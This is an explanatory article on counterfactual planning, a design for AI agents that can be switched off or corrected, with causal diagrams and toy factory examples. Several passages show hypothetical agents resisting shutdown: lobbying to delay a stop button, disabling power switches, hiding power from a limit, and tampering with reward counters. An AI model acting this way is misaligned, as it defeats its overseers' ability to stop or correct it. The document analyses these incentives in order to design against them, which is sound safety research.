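# Counterfactual planning: AI agents that plan in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world

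## What problem is counterfactual planning meant to solve?

Counterfactual planning is a way of designing AI agents so that people can switch them off, or give them a new goal, while they run. The agent works out which action would be best in an imaginary world that differs from the real one in some chosen respect, and then performs that action in the real world. For example, an agent can have a working stop button but plan in a world where pressing the button does nothing to it. Guarding the button has no direct benefit in that world, so the agent doesn't have that reason to guard it.

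In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed the approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman's main concern is a badly specified goal. Whether people write a goal by hand or have a machine learn it from examples, they will probably leave something out, and a powerful agent may do great harm while achieving the goal exactly as specified. If nobody can get the goal right the first time, people need a way to stop the agent once they notice the mistake, and they would also like to correct the goal without scrapping the agent.

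### Why an agent might resist

The argument about shutdown uses a few terms from decision theory. An *agent* is a system that uses sensors and actuators to pursue a goal on its own. At each time step, the agent's surroundings are in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*, which influences the next state, usually with some randomness. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. Designers specify the goal with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The *discount factor*, written γ, is greater than 0 and at most 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The *expected utility* of a policy is the discounted sum of all the rewards, averaged over the possible outcomes. A reward maximiser follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

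*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses a simulated car factory to show what can go wrong. The agent running the factory can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button that means "no more petrol cars", and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step six. But the agent can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the freed capacity to lobby, which makes people press the button earlier or later.

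Each step of lobbying loses the agent 2 points, but each step of delay in pressing the button gains it 10, because ten petrol cars bring in 20 points and ten electric cars only 10. In the simulations, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. When one lobbying action delayed the press by two steps, nobody pressed the button during the factory's entire life of 25 steps. The agent obeys the button perfectly once someone presses it, but it has a reason to prevent anyone from doing so.

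Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by continuing to run. Changing the agent's goal raises the same difficulty, because an agent that later pursues a different goal will do badly at its current one. Even if the agent understands that its programmers meant something different, it still judges the correction by the goal it has now. This isn't a problem for a self-driving car whose machinery can't reach its off switch, but it becomes one for agents that can find new ways to act on the world, for instance through an internet connection.

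An obvious remedy is to adjust the rewards, but the adjustment has to be exact. In the factory, giving the agent 2 points for each electric car built after the press removes the incentive to lobby. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an early press. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this in a three-step model. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press. It will also accept a loss to bring the press about if the reward is too high, which could mean deliberately doing harm so that alarmed programmers press the button. Earlier designs had the agent calculate the right compensation itself, as a balancing term.

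Soares and colleagues think penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button are no better. The agent would still have a reason to resist, and would look for a form of resistance that the penalty didn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to resist, and counterfactual planning has the same aim.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether agents would resist shutdown by default, because staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Whether the agent resists then depends on which goals it has and how it weighs them. An agent that cares about the outcome may also take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would end badly, and then prefer to stop.

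Thorstad criticises the use of shutdown arguments to support claims of existential risk. The objection is strong there, because those claims depend on agents that would resist even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against the case for a stop button. The factory agent lobbies because its reward function contains nothing about the public's wishes, and Holtman starts from the assumption that designers will leave things out. A reward maximiser may resist, depending on its goal, and a stop button is most valuable when the goal lacks whatever would have made the agent stop willingly.

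### The 2015 requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. They study the stop button as a small test case. The programmers have a normal goal, possibly flawed, and a separate goal that describes shutting down, and they must combine the two into one utility function. That function should meet five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
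2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents (further agents that the first one makes or starts) and successors only in so far as those obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Under their broader definition, a corrigible agent should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should tend to repair a broken stop button, or at least report the fault, and it should preserve people's ability to shut it down when it modifies itself or builds new systems. None of the five covers repairs, so an agent could meet all of them and still let its stop button break.

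Some requirements on the list are also in tension. Making a sub-agent obey shutdown commands takes time and effort, and an agent that otherwise pursues only its normal goal has no reason to make that effort. Soares and colleagues note that the agent should not simply do whatever it takes, because it might then use large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Thorstad would drop the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

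None of the designs in the 2015 paper met all five desiderata. Holtman's 2019 paper proves that a later design does, provided the world contains nothing hostile enough to break the safety layer. An April 2020 revision adds that an agent can provably meet all five and still be less corrigible than one would like. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a goal-conversion method that meets every desideratum except the one about sub-agents, and offers an extension to address that one.

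*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five criteria across a certain class of problems. In these problems the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or overwrite its future rewards with a high constant. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected reward given what they believe about the world. It does not directly rule out a counterfactual planner, which maximises reward in a model of the world that its designers know to be inaccurate.

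Soares and colleagues had already noted that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix one flaw in the balancing approach, but they left the idea to future work. A game of dice illustrates what Holtman means by "counterfactual".

### Two dice and a changed world

A *world model* is a mathematical description of a world, real or imaginary, that also states what each variable stands for. In Holtman's example a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. X is the number on the green die, Y the number on the red die and S the score. The diagram has a circle, or *node*, for each variable, and arrows that show which values help to determine which others:

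X → S ← Y

The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a function written above it. For X and Y, this function is D, which gives each number from 1 to 6 a probability of 1/6. For S, it is the sum of the two incoming values.

The drawing can be read as a simulator that rolls one die to set X, rolls another to set Y, and sets S to their sum. It also defines the probability of every outcome as a product with one factor for each node. The green die contributes D(x), the red die contributes D(y), and the score contributes 1 if it equals x + y and 0 otherwise. A green 2, a red 5 and a score of 7 therefore have probability 1/6 · 1/6 · 1 = 1/36, while the same throw with a score of 8 has probability 0. Adding up such products gives any other probability in the game. For example, P(S=12) is 1/36, since only a double six gives that score.

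We can call this diagram f, for *factual*, and make a copy called c, for *counterfactual*. In c, the constant 6 replaces the function above the red die, as if the die had a six on every side, and everything else stays the same. Subscripts show which diagram a variable belongs to, so S_f is the score in the original game and S_c is the score in the altered one.

This kind of change is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill. Suppose the knob is on high and somebody sets the flame to low by other means. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. An intervention overrides the equation for one node, cutting any arrows into it, and keeps the other equations. Its effects therefore travel only forward along the arrows.

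Holtman gives the probability that the counterfactual score beats the factual one as P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6. This figure requires the green die to show the same number in both worlds. If the green die shows 4 and the real red die shows 3, the factual score is 7 and the counterfactual score is 10. If the real red die shows 6 instead, both scores are 10. Because the green die adds the same amount to both scores, S_c is larger whenever the real red die shows 1 to 5, which happens five times in six.

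Holtman doesn't state the assumption that both worlds share one throw of the green die. If the die were thrown again in each world, the answer would be 20/27. Sharing the throw is the standard convention, though. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines models in which all the randomness is in background variables, and an intervention changes the function at a node but leaves those variables the same. The counterfactual world is then the same game with one change, rather than a separate game with its own throw.

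### Adding decisions and rewards

To describe an agent, the diagrams need two more shapes. A square is a *decision node*, where the agent chooses an action, and arrows into it show what the agent knows when it chooses. A diamond is a *utility node*, which holds a reward. A diagram with both is called a *causal influence diagram*.

A small extension to the dice game illustrates them. Before the throw, the player can now give up one point to swap the red die for one that always shows 6. The choice is a square with arrows to the red die and the score, and the score becomes a diamond. In the factual world, not swapping gives an expected score of 7 and swapping gives 3.5 + 6 − 1 = 8.5, so the best policy is to swap. In the counterfactual world, the red die shows 6 whatever the player does, so there is no arrow from the choice to the red die. Not swapping now gives 9.5 and swapping still gives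 8.5, so the best policy is not to swap.

A counterfactual planner chooses an action by planning in the second world, then takes that action in the first. It keeps its point and, on average, ends up 1.5 points worse off than it could have been. Its designers know this in advance and accept it because they want a player that spends no points on controlling the red die.

Holtman's agents face a long series of such choices. The diagram has a row of state nodes S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, and here S stands for a state, no longer for a score. Each state has an arrow to the square A_t for the action taken in it, and the state and the action together have arrows to the next state. The diamonds R_t hold the rewards, and the expected utility of the whole diagram is

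U = E(R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …),

where E stands for the average over chance. The same symbol, π*, stands above every square, since one policy governs all the decisions. To find it, redraw the squares as ordinary circles, write a candidate policy above them, calculate U, and keep the candidate for which U is highest. In practice that calculation is usually too large to do exactly, and a real agent would settle for a reasonably good policy.

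### Theory or specification

A diagram of this kind can be used as a *theory* or as a *specification*. Suppose someone watches the dice game and sees a green 1, a red 1 and a score of 12. This observation refutes the diagram if it is a theory of the game, but if it is a specification of how to play, the diagram still holds and the player has added up wrongly.

Judea Pearl, whose system of causal models Holtman adopts, mostly uses such models as theories that help people interpret statistical data. Holtman uses them as specifications of the output that an agent's *compute core* (the hardware and software that turn sensor readings into action commands) must produce for each input. This affects which criticisms make sense. For example, the diagrams give the agent a fixed policy function, while a real machine might tamper with its own software. Such a diagram could easily be false as a theory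 of real machines, but as a specification it requires the builders to keep the software as they wrote it, so the fair question is whether they can.

The same applies to the inaccurate world model inside the agent. If the specification describes a red die with six on every side, the agent should calculate its move as though the die were like that, even if the real die is ordinary. An engineer who changed the description to match the real die would build the wrong agent.

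## How can an agent learn in one world and plan in another?

The dice player knows the odds from the start, so its designers can put one false die into its model and leave everything else true. An agent that runs a factory has to learn most of the odds from experience, and it keeps learning while it works. If its designers want it to plan with a model that is deliberately wrong in one respect, it has to learn about everything else without correcting that error.

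Holtman handles this by drawing a separate diagram for each world. The *learning world* is the world the agent acts in and learns from, usually the real one. The *planning world* is a model inside the agent's compute core that it uses to work out its best action.

### Acting and keeping a record

The learning world diagram has the same row of states (S_0, S_1 and so on) and actions as before. S without a number describes how the agent's environment truly responds, with S(s′, s, a) giving the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Sensors and actuators count as part of the environment, so an arrow into an action node stands for the sensor signals that reach the compute core, and an arrow out of it stands for the commands the core sends out.

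A second row of nodes holds the *observational record*, o. At each step the agent adds an entry containing the new state, the old state and the action it took in between. The record may start empty or already contain many entries from earlier training, perhaps in a simulator.

A learning system 𝓛 turns the record o into a learned prediction function L = 𝓛(o), the agent's estimate of S. Holtman leaves open how 𝓛 works, so it could be a neural network or a simple table of counts.

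In an invented example, an agent controls the heater in a room that is either cold or warm. At each step it can heat or wait. Heating a cold room makes it warm with probability 0.8, and waiting leaves it cold. The agent doesn't know this probability, but in its record, the room became warm seven of the ten times the agent heated it from cold, so a learning system that just counts will estimate 0.7.

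### Planning from the present state

To choose its next action, the agent builds a planning world p, a diagram with decisions and rewards that starts from the present state s. In this diagram, L appears above the later states, replacing the S of the learning world, and the reward function R appears above the rewards. The best policy in p is π*_p.

The agent takes the action in the real world that π*_p would take in state s. The environment responds, a new entry is added to the record, and 𝓛 produces a new L. At the next step, the compute core builds a new planning world from the new state, so the agent carries out only the first action of each plan.

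Suppose the heater agent gets 10 points if the room is warm at the end of a step and loses 2 points for heating. If it looks one step ahead from a cold room, heating is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 points and waiting is worth 0, so it heats. If the room becomes warm, the agent has now recorded eight successes in eleven tries, and its estimate rises from 0.7 to about 0.73.

Holtman calls this agent the *factual planner*, or FP, and defines it in one line:

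π(o, s) = π*_p(s), with L = 𝓛(o)

The left side is π, the policy the agent follows in the learning world, which takes the record o and the present state s as inputs. The right side is the best policy in the planning world, applied to the same state. The record affects the right side through L, which is part of the planning world. The planner is "factual" because its planning world is meant to forecast the learning world as accurately as the agent's learning allows.

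An agent that always follows its plan may never find out that the plan is wrong. Suppose the heater's record is empty and L's initial estimate is that heating works one time in ten. Heating seems worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so the agent waits and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Holtman's variant FPX takes a random action with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise follows the plan. Outside a simulator, random actions can do damage.

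### What counts as good learning

Holtman calls a learning system *perfect* if, from some time step onwards, L is certain to equal S. This is possible in some toy worlds but generally impossible in complex ones. A learning system is *reasonable* if, from some time step onwards, L is certain to be a good enough approximation of S, written L ≈ S. How close the approximation must be depends on the application. For the heater, an estimate within 0.05 of the true 0.8 might be good enough.

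The definition requires certainty, which is hard to achieve in a world that involves chance. The heater could fail a hundred times in a row, and an estimate based on counting would then be far off. Such a run is extremely unlikely but possible, so this simple learner never strictly meets the definition. In practice, a builder would have to settle for a learner that very probably meets it, and any safety argument that relies on L ≈ S would then also hold only very probably.

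Neither definition includes a reward. L is good if it predicts the environment well, whatever the agent does with the predictions. Designers can therefore change the rest of the planning world without changing how the agent learns. If they raise the penalty for heating from 2 points to 8, the value of heating becomes 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 and the agent waits, while L stays the same.

They can also make the planning world false. Suppose they leave the rewards as they were, but always start the planning world from a warm room, even when the real room is cold. If a warm room stays warm for the next step, waiting scores 10 and heating scores 8, so the agent does nothing. It has still learned as much about heating as before. More experience won't fix the problem, because experience changes L, and the error is in the planning world's starting state.

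People usually judge a learning agent by how close it comes to the highest reward it could get. By that standard the useless heater looks like a bad learner, and training it for more reward would tend to remove the false starting state. Holtman thinks this standard makes stop buttons look harder to build than they are, because people who use it overlook the option of combining good predictions with a deliberately bad plan.

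Learning in one world and planning in another is easiest in *model-based* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans with the predictions. All of Holtman's planners are model-based, and engineers could build them by modifying existing designs. A *model-free* agent learns directly from its rewards which actions to take, so it has no separate L that a designer could move into a different planning world. Holtman thinks model-free versions are also possible, but the most direct way of training one might take impractically long.

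All this depends on having a workable test for L ≈ S. Holtman suggests requiring a minimum score on a benchmark that compares the two. The benchmark can't consist only of past data, because a lookup table that stored the whole record would score perfectly but be useless in a new situation. L ≈ S has to hold for every combination of state and action, including those the agent has never tried, and in a complex environment nobody can test them all. Learning systems usually handle the untested combinations by preferring the simplest function that fits the record, which tends to work but isn't guaranteed to.

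Accuracy over a single step can also be misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of a learned world model on a navigation task called TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for reaching distant goals. The comparison includes only three versions, and differences in how much past context they used could also explain the result. Still, it's a good reason to test L over plans as long as the ones the agent will make.

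Most real agents also see only part of their surroundings, so the planning world has to start from an estimate of the present state, which the agent builds from its sensor readings over time. The agent may also store states in its own format, which makes it impossible to compare L with S directly. Holtman therefore compares sensor readings instead. For every starting state and every action, the readings in the planning world should be close to those the real sensors would give. A model that is accurate in this sense may come to include the agent's own hardware, which causes separate problems.

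### Why one diagram is not enough

Before Holtman's paper, researchers usually drew the whole agent in one diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents what an agent doesn't know about its environment as a hidden variable, with arrows to the states or rewards that depend on it. Arrows also run from past states and rewards to the agent's decisions, because the agent can use those states and rewards to infer the hidden variable.

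This is a compact way to draw an agent that makes the best use of what it has seen. But L doesn't appear in the diagram, and the same arrows describe both how the world works and the model the agent plans with. If a designer deletes the arrow from a stop button to the agent's later actions, the diagram describes a world where the button is broken. With two diagrams, the designer can delete the arrow from the planning world and keep it in the learning world.

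Holtman added the second diagram after a single one proved inadequate. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent whose reward includes a balancing term, so that it gains nothing by delaying a change of goal. Holtman acknowledges that the paper's diagram of this agent "also perfectly models" an agent that lacks the balancing term and lobbies just as the car factory agent did. The two agents differ only in the formula for the reward, which the diagram's nodes and arrows don't show.

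A single diagram can contain a counterfactual world, though. Everitt and colleagues draw such a diagram for a question-answering system by placing actual and imaginary versions of events side by side and linking them. So the second diagram probably doesn't allow anything that a sufficiently elaborate single diagram couldn't. But it gives the learned function a visible place and lets a reader find the deliberate error by comparing the two diagrams.

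### An agent that plans only a few steps ahead

Holtman's simplest counterfactual planner is the *short time horizon agent*, or STH. It has the same learning world as FP and learns in the same way, but its planning world stops after N steps. Its definition is almost the same too:

π(o, s) = π*_st(s), with L = 𝓛(o)

Here st is the shortened planning world. The agent acts indefinitely, but its designers deliberately make it plan at every step on the false assumption that the world has only N steps left.

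One way to calculate the plan is to work backwards from the end. Let V_n(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from state s with n steps left. Then V_0(s) = 0, since nothing counts after the end, and

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} L(s′, s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV_n(s′)]

For each action, the formula takes each possible next state, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what can follow, and multiplies the sum by the probability of that state under L. It then adds up the results, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Holtman had used equations of this kind in 2020 for a more practical reason, to let an agent finish its calculations in a finite time. The equations allow the best action to depend on how many steps are left, whereas the diagram has the same policy above every square. The equations and the diagram agree in general only if the state includes a clock.

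Suppose a factory makes 10 paperclips per step, and the agent gets one point for each paperclip, with no discounting. The agent can stop production for one step to install a better machine, after which the factory makes 13 per step.

| Steps counted | Never install | Install at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 39 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 |
| 25 | 250 | 312 |

With N = 4, the agent doesn't install the machine. At each later step it again looks four steps ahead, gets the same figures and makes the same choice. After 25 steps it has made 250 paperclips, when it could have made 312. L correctly predicts what the machine would do, but the planning world ends one step too early for the machine to make up for the paperclips lost while installing it.

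Holtman claims that this short-sightedness has three safety benefits, one of which is easier oversight. The agent won't start a project that brings rewards only after more than N steps, so the people watching it don't have to work out whether a harmless-looking action is the beginning of a long scheme.

This is true of each plan taken separately, but the agent makes a new plan at every step. We can change the illustration so that an upgrade still uses up one step of production but raises output by half, and the agent can repeat it as often as it likes. With N = 4, upgrading now and then producing for three steps gives 3 × 15 = 45 paperclips, while producing for all four gives 40, so the agent upgrades. At the next step the comparison is 67.5 against 60, so it upgrades again, and it does the same at every later step. After ten steps the factory could make about 577 paperclips per step, but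 it hasn't made any. The agent never plans more than four steps ahead, yet its capacity grows without limit, which is what an overseer would worry about.

The second benefit is that the reward function becomes easier to write. If designers misjudge how good or bad a far-future event would be, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety, because the agent doesn't plan that far ahead. But the cut-off also applies to the parts of the reward function they got right, so a penalty for poisoning a river has no effect if the poison takes N + 1 steps to reach the water.

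Finally, an agent that plans only N steps ahead has a weakness that people could exploit in an all-out fight against it. For instance, they could offer it something attractive now that will cripple it later. Unfortunately, anyone who plans further ahead than the agent can exploit the same weakness. A person or another machine with long-term aims could reward the agent promptly for each piece of work, and the agent would help with a scheme it would never have started itself.

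How much the design reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) studies battery scheduling with plans that cover a limited window, which moves forward in time. A window that is too short misses important future events. But with perfect information about the future, profit stops rising once the window reaches a certain length, which the paper calls the effective planning horizon. If the safety limit N is at least that long, it does not reduce profit.

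Some current planners look only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that uses a learned world model to plan six steps ahead in control tasks, replanning from a fresh observation at every step. Longer plans weren't uniformly better in its tests, because prediction errors build up and the calculation takes longer. A small planning horizon N would barely hurt performance on tasks like these. It would do more harm when running a company or developing a drug, where most of the value comes from investments that take years to pay off.

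A short plan doesn't by itself make an agent short-sighted, however. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the rewards over a few steps and, to avoid being short-sighted, includes an estimate of the long-term value of the plan's final state. In the paper's test, planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one step ahead, and nine steps eventually did no better than five. STH has no such estimate, because V_0 is zero. An engineer who added one to improve performance would remove the safety feature, even if N stayed the same.

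N also has to correspond to a known length of time. A capable planner might plan in chunks larger than single time steps, such as "order more steel", which could take an hour or a month. The agent then needs a good estimate of how long each chunk lasts, or its horizon may be much longer than its designers intended.

Even a reliable short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to guard a stop button. In the first paperclip factory, with N = 4, L might predict that someone will cut the power after the next step. The agent then expects 10 paperclips if it carries on as normal. If it can spend that step blocking the switch instead, it expects 30 from the three steps that follow, so it blocks the switch. Cutting the horizon to a single step would remove this particular incentive, but then the agent couldn't plan at all.

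## How are the stop button and the other interlocks built?

A planner that looks only four steps ahead still blocks a power switch, because its planning world correctly shows that using the switch ends production. Holtman's *safety interlock agent*, or SI, can plan any number of steps ahead, but in its planning world the stop button doesn't stop it.

A safety interlock stops a machine when a set condition is met. For example, a microwave oven's interlock turns it off when the door opens. SI has three interlocks: a stop button that people press, a timer that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, and a power limit that stops the agent when it becomes able to achieve too much.

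### The operating mode

SI's learning world is the factual planner's with one more row of nodes. The node M_t holds the agent's *operating mode*, which is either go or stop. The policy has two cases:

π(o, s, m) = π*_p(s) if m = go

π(o, s, m) = Null if m = stop

In go mode, SI does what the factual planner does. In stop mode it takes the null action, which means doing nothing.

A second function, μ_t, sets the mode at each step from the record, the present state and the previous mode:

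μ_t(o, s, m) = stop if m = stop, or stop_pressed(s), or t > T_max, or U_p > U_max

μ_t(o, s, m) = go otherwise

Here stop_pressed(s) is true if the button is down in state s, T_max is the number of steps the agent may run, U_p is the expected utility of the planning world, and U_max is the power limit. An agent in stop mode stays there, so releasing the button doesn't restart it. The check comes before the action, so the power limit can stop the agent before its first step.

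Doing nothing isn't always safe, for example if the agent is driving a lorry. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could switch to a prepared shutdown policy instead, which for the lorry might mean pulling over.

The planning world p is the same diagram that the factual planner uses to forecast its real future. It is false for SI, because the real agent now has an operating mode and the agent in the diagram doesn't. The button is still in the planning world, since it is a physical object and part of the state, and L can predict when people will press it. But the agent there has no mode for the press to change, so it keeps working.

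Experience doesn't correct this error. The record entries from a stopped agent have Null as the action, and L learns from them what happens when the agent does nothing. L doesn't need to account for why the agent did nothing, because it predicts the environment, not the agent's choices.

This works only if the interlock acts inside the compute core. A switch that cut the factory's electricity would change how the environment responds to the agent's commands. L would learn this change, and the planner would have the usual incentive to guard the switch.

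### A factory that people are about to stop

In this example with invented numbers, an agent runs a factory that makes 10 paperclips a step for 10 steps. The agent gets one point per paperclip, with no discounting. People will press the stop button after step 2 unless the agent spends step 1 disabling it instead of making paperclips.

A factual planner whose planning world includes the operating mode correctly predicts that it will make 20 paperclips if it leaves the button alone. Disabling the button takes one step, but the planner can then work for the other nine and make 90, so it disables the button.

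In SI's planning world, people also press the button after step 2, but the agent keeps producing until step 10 and makes 100 paperclips. Disabling the button still takes a step, so the agent would make only 90. SI therefore leaves the button alone, and in the real world the press stops the agent after it has made 20 paperclips.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable it in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual planner's planning world | 20 | 90 |
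| SI's planning world | 100 | 90 |
| Real world | 20 | 90 |

SI's forecast is 80 paperclips too high, entirely because of the missing mode. L represents the factory, the button and the people correctly. When SI plans again at step 2, it compares 90 with 80 and reaches the same decision.

The factual planner has what Holtman calls a *direct incentive* to control the button, meaning a reason that comes from the signal's effect on the agent itself. SI has no such incentive, though it may have other reasons to interfere, such as when blocking the button would help it coerce people into making paperclips. It also has no reason to protect the button. If disabling the button didn't lower a plan's score, both plans would score 100 and SI might choose either.

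Holtman thinks it confuses two agents to argue that a sufficiently intelligent SI would realise it could have made 90 paperclips and would therefore remove its interlocks. The reward function R belongs to the agent in the planning world, which has no interlocks to remove. The agent in the learning world just follows the policy π. We can describe it as maximising a different reward function, which gives it 1 point whenever it takes the action π specifies and 0 points otherwise. Under that reward function, SI is perfectly rational when it lets people stop it.

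Holtman points out that the same trick makes any behaviour rational. So it answers the claim that SI's design contradicts itself, but it isn't evidence about what a trained system would do.

### Why not just hide the button?

A simpler option is to build a stop button and not tell the agent about it. Holtman also presented these agents in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A reader there asked what SI offered over a hidden button.

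In the factory, the two designs behave alike at first. A factual planner that doesn't know about the button also expects 100 paperclips if it keeps working. But it might see people stop a similar machine, or read about its own design online. It would then expect only 20 paperclips if it keeps working and 90 if it disables the button, so disabling the button becomes the better plan.

Holtman answered that it's hard to keep a reasonably curious agent from eventually finding out about the button, so safety depends on what the agent does afterwards. Even if SI knows where the button is, how people press it and that they will press it after step 2, it still compares 100 with 90.

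Both designs rely on the agent planning with something false. A hidden button requires an error in L, which the learning system is supposed to correct. SI puts the falsehood in the overall structure of the planning world, which the designers write by hand, and the learning system only fills in L. People can therefore test SI's button and discuss it openly, whereas a hidden button is useful only while everyone keeps it secret.

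Holtman claims only a very low probability that SI will start to care about its button. The probability is zero if L equals S exactly, but otherwise the learning system could make a large and specific mistake, such as predicting that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the factory. In the example, SI would then expect 20 paperclips if it left the button alone and 90 if it disabled it, so it would disable the button. Holtman therefore wants the agent to start work with an L that is already a good approximation of S, and with a learning system that is unlikely to make large mistakes later.

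### The timer and the power limit

The timer is for situations where nobody can press the button. If T_max is 5 in the factory and nobody presses the button, SI stops after making 50 paperclips, although it had initially planned to make 100. Like the button, the timer is missing from the planning world, so SI has no direct incentive to tamper with it.

Unlike the short time horizon agent, which plans for N steps but acts indefinitely, SI acts for at most T_max steps but plans as though it will never be stopped. SI may therefore start a project whose benefits come only after the timer runs out, and it won't prepare for being stopped. The timer also doesn't limit how much SI does before the time is up.

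The power limit is meant for an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, or builds a better system, so quickly that people can't press the stop button in time, perhaps because they are still working out what is happening. Instead of relying on people to react, this interlock checks U_p, the expected utility of the agent's best plan, which the agent has to calculate anyway.

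Holtman treats such a number as a measure of power, while machine learning researchers usually treat it as a measure of intelligence. This notion of power comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defined it in *Power* (1938) as "the production of intended effects". For an AI agent, the reward function specifies the intended effects, and U_p is how much of them the agent expects to produce.

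On this definition, it doesn't matter where the ability comes from. Russell compared power to energy, which changes from one form into another, and thought that trying to isolate one form, especially economic power, led to serious errors. An agent that is good at persuasion can raise money, and an agent with money can buy computers. A monitor that watched only the agent's hardware might miss the first stage of this process, but U_p would rise as soon as L predicted that persuasion could lead to more paperclips.

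U_p also counts what any sub-agents would achieve for the main agent. If the main agent plans to build a much more capable sub-agent, the limit may stop the main agent before it finishes building. If U_p passes the limit only after the sub-agent has started, the interlock stops the main agent but not the sub-agent. The sub-agent probably has no interlocks of its own, because adding them wouldn't have produced more paperclips.

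Because U_p is a forecast, the limit can stop the agent before it gains power. Suppose U_max is 150 in the factory, and the agent finds a way to take over its competitors and make 1,000 paperclips a step from step 5 on. U_p is then 4 × 10 + 6 × 1,000 = 6,040, and the interlock stops the agent at once, while the factory still makes 10 a step. A limit on actual production would not stop the agent until step 5, when it would already control the other factories.

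*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explains that shutting down an AI for being too capable normally fails because an AI that wants to preserve itself may already be able to prevent the shutdown by the time anyone recognises the danger. Researchers have also proposed *tripwires*, which monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions, but it may be unclear what to look for, especially if the AI wants to avoid detection.

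A factual planner that knew about U_max would have an incentive to get around the limit. It might delay the takeover until it had disabled the interlock, or try to make its estimate look smaller. In SI's planning world, nothing happens when U_p passes 150, so SI has no direct incentive to stay below the limit or to hide its power from the interlock. It might still hide its power from people if L predicted that they would interfere. But the planner chooses the takeover because its expected reward is high, and the interlock checks that same expected reward.

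Conitzer proposes giving the AI a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being useful. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed software environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a shutdown button. For example, the designers could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would then visit the site to get itself shut down.

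This design responds to the AI's actual abilities and needs no estimate of utility. But the designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide a way out for each. They must also ensure that an AI with the goal of being switched off doesn't pursue it destructively, for instance by first creating other AIs to keep it off. SI doesn't have this goal, so it avoids that risk, but it also won't help anyone to stop it.

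The power limit also helps against *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its reward instead of earning it. The factory agent might find a way to alter its paperclip counter to report 10^10000 paperclips. Even a 1% chance of success adds about 10^9998 to U_p, so the interlock stops the agent as soon as the planner finds the option.

### Choosing the limit

U_p has no natural unit. In the factory, U_p starts at 100, so a U_max of 150 lets output grow by half. If the designers count boxes of ten paperclips instead, the best plan stays the same but U_p falls to 10, and a U_max of 150 would let output grow fifteenfold. U_p also depends on the discount factor γ. A factory that makes 10 paperclips a step forever has a U_p of 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Anyone who changes R or γ therefore has to recalculate U_max.

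Some reward functions make the limit nearly useless. As a separate precaution against tampering, Holtman suggests capping the reward for each step at M, such as 5,000 paperclips. With γ = 0.9, U_p can then never exceed 50,000, so a U_max above 50,000 will never stop the agent. A lower U_max might not help much either. If the agent already expects almost the full 50,000, it could acquire a great deal of power to make that outcome slightly more certain, and this would barely raise U_p.

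Even with a suitable reward function, the designers have to decide how much power is too much. If they set U_max at 150, a free upgrade that let a harmless factory make 16 paperclips a step would raise U_p to 160, and the interlock would shut the factory down. SI wouldn't refuse the upgrade to avoid being shut down, because it plans as if the limit weren't there. If they set U_max much higher, the agent may become dangerous before it reaches the limit.

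The agent can also do harm without much power. If poisoning a river let it make 11 paperclips a step instead of 10, U_p would rise only to 110. The limit stops harmful plans only when their expected reward is large, so the stop button is still needed for the rest.

Designers can't just copy a limit that works for another agent. Russell gives the example of two artists who both want to paint good pictures and become rich. If one succeeds only in painting well and the other only in becoming rich, we can't tell which has more power. Similarly, a paperclip agent and a medical agent could both have a U_p of 100 without being equally powerful.

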